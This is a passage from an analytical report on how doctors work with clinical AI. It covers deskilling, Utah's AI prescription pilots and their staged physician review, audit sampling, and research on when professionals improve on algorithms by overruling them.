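The argument is persuasive, but the available evidence is mixed and mostly about a different task. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who trained in colonoscopy using AI with doctors who trained conventionally. Those who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study is limited evidence, because it covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records. In Norway, the less experienced doctors performed about as well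 after losing the AI as before they had it, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Trainees may learn more from colonoscopy software than from a chatbot. The software marks a spot on the screen while the trainee is already looking, so the trainee immediately sees what they overlooked. A chatbot's finished list of diagnoses provides feedback only if the trainee wrote a list first. The colonoscopy results are therefore weak grounds for optimism about diagnostic reasoning. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of second-year medical students, notes that little research has examined automation bias this early in training.

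### Skills that may safely lapse

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But losing a skill isn't always harmful. Doctors no longer diagnose diabetes by tasting urine, for example, and patients are no worse off. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in the article, hopes people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are willing to hand over.

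*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) gives a better example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive. When younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, Chehade worried that they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, the newer techniques have improved enough that surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen, so the old skill is less necessary.

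Before letting a skill lapse, a hospital should ask what happens when the technology isn't available. Eric Poon of Duke Health told the same meeting that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital can tolerate a day of slower work if a scheduling tool fails, but a patient with a bleeding ulcer needs treatment even while the system is down. It may be enough for some staff to keep the skill, as long as one of them is always on duty.

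The hospital should also ask whether anyone needs the skill to supervise the technology. A surgeon can tell that a keyhole operation is going badly without being good at open surgery. Diagnosis is different, because doctors spot errors in the software's diagnosis using largely the same reasoning they use to make their own. In the skin study, the doctors with the lowest unaided accuracy were also the most likely to be deferential, although this is partly due to how the researchers defined deference. If a hospital lets its doctors' diagnostic skill fade, it can't keep relying on their approval as a safeguard.

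## Systems that act without a professional deciding the case

An autonomous system decides individual cases without a doctor, so no doctor can accept bad advice from it. People choose beforehand which patients and treatments the software may handle, take over the cases it refers to them, and check some of its decisions later.

Eye screening is the best-established medical example. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many miss. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes, and patients with a positive result go to a specialist.

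In 2024, Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of this arrangement in 164 young people with diabetes. Half had the automated examination at their diabetes clinic, and the others got the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. The clinic did the automated examination on the spot, which makes the first group's completion rate less impressive, but 64 per cent of those with a positive result from the software then went to a specialist. The trial didn't measure whether the automated examination helped patients keep their sight.

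### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Unlike an eye-screening system, which refers patients to a doctor, a prescribing system treats them. Utah has gone further than most places in allowing AI to do this. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with a regulator to suspend state rules for a limited trial. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and asthma.

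The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although it is titled a draft, sets the terms under which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other drugs, changes in health and any blood tests due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

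The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. If the answers conflict, or the database shows a different dose, it must pass the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a physician.

The agreement reduces human review in stages. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

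The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now approve 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. This was sensible because the approved list has nearly 200 medicines, and 250 renewals of cholesterol tablets would reveal very little about how the AI handles blood thinners.

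A licensed physician's name still appears on every renewal, but it no longer shows that a doctor considered whether this patient should have the drug. Under the agreement, the state won't discipline a physician who served only as the named prescriber, relied on the AI and never contacted the patient, though patients can still sue.

### What the first results show

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At least one of two physicians agreed in 97 per cent, according to a summary on Human Progress. The AI sent the remaining 28 per cent to a physician. Reviewers considered 69 per cent of these referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

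In about 3 per cent of the renewals the system recommended, neither physician agreed. An autonomous system would have sent those renewals to the pharmacy. They would not necessarily have harmed patients, because a physician may refuse a renewal just to ask one more question. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

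These figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They were checking a recommendation rather than assessing each case from scratch, so automation bias may have made them agree more often. The state has begun an independent review.

It is also hard to say how much agreement is enough. Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the rate at which doctors agree with the AI a benchmark but sets no figure. A separate pilot with Legion Health for renewing psychiatric medicines requires more than 98 per cent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's AI would have failed that test, but a second doctor might have failed it too. State officials noted in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed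 with each other. A fair threshold should account for how often doctors disagree with each other and give more weight to dangerous disagreements than to harmless ones.

Physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The published results therefore describe a system with physician review. They can help the state decide whether to remove that review, but they don't show what happens once it is removed.

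### Prescribing for new patients

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. Unlike a renewal, this doesn't rely on a doctor's earlier decision that the patient should have the drug. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

The AI uses photographs of the face and answers to a set of clinical questions to choose among topical treatments that people have approved in advance, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Hard stops, which restrict the doctor in hospital prescribing, here prevent the software from choosing a treatment for anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

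ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. Bruce puts the end of this stage at the 500th patient.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

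The state's own account of such pilots describes somewhat stricter oversight at the start. Two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and the AI can't advance without at least 95 per cent agreement and no missed hard stops. The final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions, rather than a weekly sample.

Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations, so the 95 per cent requirement may not be much of an obstacle. The stakes are fairly low, though, because the wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin or do nothing. Treating another disease as acne would be a worse error.

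A hundred patients is also too few to rule out uncommon harms. If 3 per cent of the AI's prescriptions were harmful, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that the first 100 included no harmful ones. Detecting such harms therefore depends largely on later checks.

### What a sample can detect

Suppose that one decision in 200 is harmful, and that a physician checks 50 decisions chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are harmless is 0.995^50, or about 78 per cent, so the physician has only about a 22 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. In general, the chance of finding at least one harmful decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of decisions that are harmful and *n* is the number checked.

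| Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one harmful decision |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 250 | 71% |
| 600 | 95% |

A physician who checked 50 decisions a week would take 12 weeks to check 600. If the system issued 500 prescriptions a week, about 30 patients would have received a harmful one by then.

This assumes that the physician recognises every harmful decision in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching one in a sample of 50 falls to about 12 per cent. A physician who checks records could easily miss some, because a patient who didn't mention a pregnancy will look suitable on the record.

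Random samples detect common faults well. Rarer faults are easier to find if reviewers check more of the cases in which a mistake would be dangerous, and if patients and pharmacists can easily report problems. Utah does some of this. Companies running pilots like Nolla's must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

Repeated mistakes are also much easier to trace in software than in a doctor's work. Doctronic's agreement requires it to log every decision point, so an auditor who finds one bad renewal can search for every other patient whose case went wrong in the same way.

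Audits become much more informative once a system has treated many people. In 2025 Brant and colleagues published an audit of Google's eye-screening software at 45 sites in southern India. They had specialists grade photographs from 4,537 patients, roughly 1 per cent of those screened. The software had detected 97 per cent of the patients with the severe forms of retinal disease they were looking for, and the others had still received a result that called for a referral. A sample that large would almost certainly include an error that affects one in 200 patients, and would give a fair idea of how common it was. A pilot with a few hundred patients can't do either as reliably, which is a good reason to expand slowly.

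### Access, cost and the doctors' objections

The main argument for these pilots is that many people can't easily see a doctor. Doctronic points out in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The company told Fortune (2026) that a renewal through its AI almost always takes less than 30 minutes. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, expects such software to let doctors manage thousands more patients.

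In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Oskowitz also argued that patients who don't take their medicines cost the US over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical spending. Easier renewals could save only part of this, since people also stop taking drugs because of the price or side effects, or because they feel well.

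In April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the Utah Academy of Family Physicians had "significant concerns" about missing guardrails.

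The board was describing how doctors ought to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that in practice a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little review of recent test results or changes in the patient's condition. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may well be more careful than that, but a good family doctor might notice something the patient didn't think to report. To find out which matters more, the state would have to compare patients' health under the two arrangements. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends the pilot partly because it lets the state measure safety, access and cost. Three months in, though, the state had no robust evidence of benefits and had left most of those measurements for later stages.

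The board also objected that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that practising medical specialists had reviewed the pilot beforehand. They refused to suspend it because a physician was still checking every renewal. That was a reasonable answer about the first stage, but the pilot is meant to move past that stage. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

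State approval may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

### Is it paternalism to bypass a professional?

Epistemic paternalism requires interference with someone's inquiry, and when Nolla's AI prescribes a cream, no doctor is inquiring into the case. A dermatologist may have lost a customer, but nobody has limited what that dermatologist can find out or how they reason. The same would be true if the patient had gone to another dermatologist, and nobody would call that paternalism toward the first one.

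However, this seems to make the charge of paternalism too easy to escape. A hospital might think its radiologists miss things on chest scans and require them to follow the software's reading. When they complain, it might let the software report the results alone. The hospital still has the same low opinion of its radiologists and now gives them no say at all, so it would be strange if this change ended the paternalism.

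An autonomous system can also cut short an inquiry a doctor has already begun. A family doctor may prescribe 90 days of a blood-pressure drug, intending to ask about dizziness when the patient wants more. If an AI renews the prescription, the doctor loses that opportunity. Utah's slides for the medical board list "disintermediation of trusted providers" (cutting them out) among the risks people had raised.

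These examples show that bypassing a doctor can interfere with an inquiry. But epistemic paternalism also requires the interference to aim at the doctor's own epistemic good, and here it doesn't. The hospital wants more accurate reports and has no interest in improving the radiologists' beliefs about scans they will no longer see. The radiologists may reasonably feel insulted or fear for their jobs, but those are different complaints. Bypassing professionals is the most complete form of displacement, but it usually isn't epistemic paternalism.

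The doctors who audit the system, however, still have to form a judgement. A company might hide the AI's decision from them until they have recorded their own, so that it doesn't influence them. If it did this without their consent, it would be withholding evidence to improve their judgement, much as a judge does with a jury. Most auditors would probably agree to it if the company asked.

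## Whether professionals improve on the system when they overrule it

Rules that keep a human in the loop are usually based on the assumption that a professional who rejects the system's advice has a good reason. Researchers have studied versions of this assumption for seventy years and have often found it to be false.

### Formulas against clinical judgement

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information in the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing them, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

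Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing expert judgement with formulas in 2000, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The two did about equally well in roughly half the studies, and the experts were clearly better in only eight. The experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that meeting a patient reveals what a formula misses.

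Most of these studies compare experts with a formula, whereas a doctor with decision support can see the formula's answer. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described an early test of doing so in *Science* in 1989. Experienced clinicians used intelligence test results to identify patients with progressive brain damage and were right in 58 per cent of cases, while a formula was right in 83 per cent. Clinicians who also saw the formula's answer were right in 75 per cent. Seeing it helped them a great deal, but they would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

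Meehl thought experts should sometimes overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, which omits broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the statistics.

A broken leg is a good reason to overrule because it is easy to verify and practically settles the question. Most of what experts notice is much weaker evidence. A doctor may feel that the 68-year-old doesn't look like someone with a heart problem, but many patients give that impression, including some who are having heart attacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula do so too often.

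Language models make genuine broken-leg cases rarer, because a doctor can often just tell the model about the leg and ask again.

### How often the professional has to be right

Suppose a decision has two options, such as admitting a patient or sending them home, and only one is correct. Whenever the doctor overrules the system, exactly one of them is right. Let *d* be the share of all cases in which the doctor overrules the system, and *q* the share of those in which the doctor is right. The doctor then corrects an error in *dq* of all cases and introduces one in *d*(1 − *q*), so accuracy changes by

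*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose a system that chooses between two options is right 85 per cent of the time, and the doctor overrules it in 10 per cent of cases. If the doctor is right in 40 per cent of those cases, the system would have been right in the other 60 per cent, so overall accuracy falls by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 percentage points, to 83 per cent. If the doctor is right in 70 per cent of them, accuracy rises to 89 per cent. The doctor breaks even at 50 per cent.

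To break even, a doctor who overrules the system has to be right half the time. A doctor who overruled this system at random would be right only 15 per cent of the time, because that is how often the system is wrong. One who is right 40 per cent of the time is fairly good at spotting the system's errors but still makes decisions worse overall. Breaking even gets harder as systems improve. If a system is wrong in only 3 per cent of cases, the doctor has to pick out a group of cases in which it is wrong half the time.

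With more than two options, the doctor and the system can disagree and both be wrong. Overruling the system then raises accuracy if the doctor is right more often than the system in the cases where the doctor overrules it.

The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they aren't for the 68-year-old. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. A doctor sends home 50 patients whom the software would have admitted, and is right about 45 of them but misses heart attacks in the other five. The doctor was far more accurate than the software in these cases, but the five missed heart attacks do as much harm as 100 unnecessary admissions, and the doctor avoided only 45.

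Suppose the doctor admits 50 patients whom the software would have sent home, and is right about only five. Accuracy falls, but on these numbers, catching five heart attacks is worth wasting 45 beds.

If a wrong decision to overrule does harm *W* and a right one prevents harm *S*, overruling is worthwhile when *q*, the probability that the doctor is right, is greater than *W*/(*W* + *S*). Here the doctor must be right about 95 per cent of the time when sending patients home against advice, but only about 5 per cent of the time when admitting them against advice. To find out whether its doctors' disagreements with the system help, a hospital should therefore count the two kinds separately.

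### What happened when managers and judges overruled

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Recruiting managers saw each applicant's result as green, yellow or red, and could hire whomever they liked. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. Longer stays mattered because the typical worker left after about three months and spent the first few weeks in paid training.

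The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-scoring applicant from the same pool went unhired. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation above the average went with job tenures about 6 per cent shorter. If managers had made exceptions because they had learned something useful in the interview, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer.

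Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job at the same place in a later month. Of these, greens stayed about 14 per cent longer, and yellows about 12 per cent longer, than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant said no. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely. Managers might also have been choosing faster workers over ones who would stay longer, but the researchers had output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that exceptions led to more productive hires. These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

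American bail judges, who decide whether to release arrested defendants until trial, seem to do no better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Software estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

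A judge may overrule the software simply because they are more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake about risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 per cent whom the software rated safest.

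On average, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the software, while the other 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent would have done better by choosing at random, though this figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues has the same main findings.

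The judges as a group seem to have been poor at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, and they may even have detained the wrong people. About 15.9 per cent of the defendants they released later missed court or were arrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone, which would mean that the detained defendants were less risky than the released ones. However, the gap is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, so it is only weak evidence that the judges detained the wrong people.

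These judges had little chance of discovering a broken leg, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who has examined a patient knows much more, but may also find too many exceptions. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that measurable differences between patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, didn't justify most departures from the treatment guidelines.

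### Outcomes that nobody observes

To know how often professionals are right to overrule the system, researchers have to know what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains someone whom the software would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. This is a serious problem for the bail study, because the share of judges who did worse than the software could be as low as 0 or as high as 98 per cent, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have offended.

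The researchers got around this by comparing judges on similar shifts, who see similar defendants because the court assigns judges by shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would be if all of them went free. To estimate the software's record, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate for a range of risk scores, and extended each line to a release rate of 100 per cent. The estimate depends on extending the lines correctly, but several other ways of extending them gave similar answers. In a more cautious version, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the software.

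In hospitals, treatment can also make it hard to tell whether a doctor was right to overrule the software. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient whom the software had classified as free of sepsis, and the patient recovers, the patient may have had sepsis or may never have needed the drug.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) faced this difficulty in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, which covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, from an American hospital system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 16 per cent of the AI's positive findings but only 2 or 3 per cent of its negative ones, and disagreed with it on about 3 per cent of scans overall. By the formula above, even perfect judgement in those cases would have raised accuracy by only about three percentage points.

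It is hard to tell how often the radiologists were right, because only 3.8 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days. In 26 of these patients, a radiologist had rejected the AI's finding of a clot, and in eight of the 26 both the radiologist and the AI found a clot on the second scan. In another 48, only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, and in 26 of the 48 neither found one on the second scan. Treatment may have dissolved some of those clots before the second scan, so the radiologists may have raised fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

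The radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time, from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second, while patient deaths stayed about the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking so carefully.

Researchers can avoid gaps in outcome data by using test cases with known answers. Recording what the doctor thought before seeing the advice also helps, as in the seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses. But doctors can't examine or question the patient in a test case, which is how they find decisive facts that the system lacks. Test cases may therefore understate what doctors can add, but researchers often can't tell from real patients' records whether doctors added anything.

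### Catching faulty scores

The best evidence that professionals can catch a system's mistakes comes from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where screeners need a supervisor's approval to reject a high risk score. After the county introduced the software in August 2016, a fault made it treat some facts in a family's records as zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and checked whether the screeners had noticed the errors.

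To a large extent they had. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported the screeners' decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others in that range.

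Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. At the top, they investigated 66 per cent of all the families the software marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

Screeners could look up the county's records themselves, so they often had the facts that the software had lost, and in that respect these were real broken-leg cases. A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern. But the screeners as a group did use the score, since their decisions followed the risk estimates more closely after the software was introduced.

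The study is weaker evidence about a system that works properly. It shows that screeners could tell when the software had miscalculated a score, not that they could improve on a correct one. They had also learned to screen calls before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well.

People may also catch errors mainly in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

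In a more recent experiment, 42 British clinicians read 12 written cases and judged whether each patient could switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* reports that the clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice. But many of their decisions were the same with the system as without it, and they opened its explanations only 9 per cent of the time when these were available. Some may therefore have ignored the incorrect advice because they were ignoring most of what the system advised.

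### When doctors combine advice badly

Doctors can also take good advice into account without improving their judgements. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to them, but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average.

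The clinical history reduced the average error by 4 per cent. This supports the usual argument for keeping a radiologist involved, since the AI was given only the X-ray. But the possible gain from combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' was modest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and the researchers estimate that an ideal combination would have scored 0.88.

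AI predictions that a condition was very unlikely helped the radiologists, but uncertain predictions did harm. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is harmless, and then sees that the AI gives a 40 per cent chance of disease. The radiologist may take this as a second sign of disease, even though the prediction is based on the same shadow.

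Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Their standard for a correct answer was the combined opinion of five specialists, so a radiologist who saw something the specialists missed would count as wrong. The AI was also a 2019 design, and radiologists might have less to add to a newer one.

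The trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 barely helped doctors but scored far higher than they did when used alone, made this problem widely known. The result is now dated, and it was always somewhat less discouraging than its reputation suggests. As Sánchez points out, the trial was consistent with a benefit to doctors of up to eight percentage points, and nobody tested why they gained so little.

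A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, was more encouraging. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than those without it. Researchers have since tried redesigning how physicians and AI work together, for example in *From Tool to Teammate*.

The most useful overview is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

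A plausible explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many such tasks. If the pattern still holds, professionals will now improve on the system less often.

There are exceptions. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that radiologists did better with an AI's support, and that the AI did better with a radiologist's support. So a person can still contribute when the AI is making the decision.

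### Whose overruling helps

The bail judges who beat the software are the best guide to useful overruling. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and had similar experience and politics. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to beat the software. Luck doesn't explain the differences in performance well, because judges who did better in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second half too.

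The better judges seem to have used different facts. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the software considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, they also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

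A doctor can apply the same distinction to the 68-year-old. Pain that follows meals is a reason to question the cardiac warning, because it bears on the diagnosis and the software doesn't take it into account. A false cardiac warning yesterday is a much worse reason, although it may feel just as persuasive.

Knowing one's own limits probably helps too. In an experiment by Caplin and colleagues, people who judged their own ability accurately gained more from AI than equally able people who did not.

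Public pressure doesn't seem to produce better judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct barely changed.

A hospital might want to let only its best doctors overrule the system, but it would have trouble identifying them. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, but its estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individual judges reliably. Suppose a doctor overrules the system 30 times in a year and the hospital somehow learns that 18 of those decisions were right. The doctor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent, so the hospital couldn't be confident that this doctor was improving on the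 system.

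## What a professional should do when the system disagrees

Even if doctors as a group overrule software too often, each doctor still has to decide what to do about the patient in front of them. Philosophers have suggested that the doctor should defer to the system, be free to overrule it, or ask a colleague. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test each proposal on an invented case and argue that none works as a general rule.

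A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. Clots in the lung can kill up to 30 per cent of untreated patients, so doctors normally prescribe anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing and new ones from forming. But this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, and anticoagulants could cause another bleed. Clots this small may not always need treatment, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

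The hospital's software, an imaginary system called PE-TER, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worries about anticoagulants because of a bad experience with them. The hospital has used PE-TER for over five years, and its recommendations are about as good as a doctor's.

### Checking for errors first

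Dr Parker should first use Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel's distinction between mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements to check whether there is a real disagreement. If she has read another patient's kidney results, or PE-TER has treated a blurred patch on the scan as a clot, she should follow the recommendation that doesn't rest on the error. The philosophical problem arises only if both recommendations pass these checks.

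It isn't entirely clear whether PE-TER took the patient's previous bleed into account. Pozzi and colleagues say it can adjust its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding. But they also suggest that it may have worked mainly from the scan, and that it compared this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a previous bleed is not generally healthy. If PE-TER ignored the bleed, Dr Parker has an easy reason to discount its advice. The case is much harder if PE-TER considered the bleed and still recommended the full dose.

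### Deferring to the more reliable source

Deference means adopting the system's conclusion in place of one's own because the system is more reliable. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, defend it as an extension of how doctors already defer to specialists. A general practitioner who can't interpret a scan adopts the specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and is right more often. If a system is better than the specialist in both respects, they argue, doctors have a duty to align their verdicts with the system's.

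This duty applies only "everything being equal". Bjerring and Busch mention that a doctor might have practical know-how that nobody can build into software, and that patients might have a right to refuse AI-assisted care. A doctor and patient may also look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's values.

As the case stands, the duty doesn't apply to Dr Parker because PE-TER is only about as good as she is, so the case lacks the main premise of the argument it is meant to test. Pozzi and colleagues say that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors, but that complaint is much weaker for diagnosis now that the best systems clearly beat generalists on written cases. A fairer test would give PE-TER a clearly better record than Dr Parker's.

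With such a record, she should normally accept PE-TER's estimates of how likely the clot is to grow and how likely the patient is to bleed. But its recommendation also depends on how bad a clot is compared with a bleed. In an invented example, if doctors monitor 1,000 patients like this one, 30 will have a serious clot and 10 a major bleed. If doctors instead give all 1,000 the full dose, 10 will have a serious clot and 50 a major bleed. The drug prevents 20 clots and causes 40 bleeds, so it is worth giving only if a clot is more than twice as bad as a bleed. Even if PE-TER predicted every one of these events correctly, its predictions would not show whether a clot is that much worse.

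Grote and Berens, whom Pozzi and colleagues also discuss, give a weaker argument for deference. In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, but the algorithm has probably learned from several experts, so Grote and Berens think deferring to it would be reasonable.

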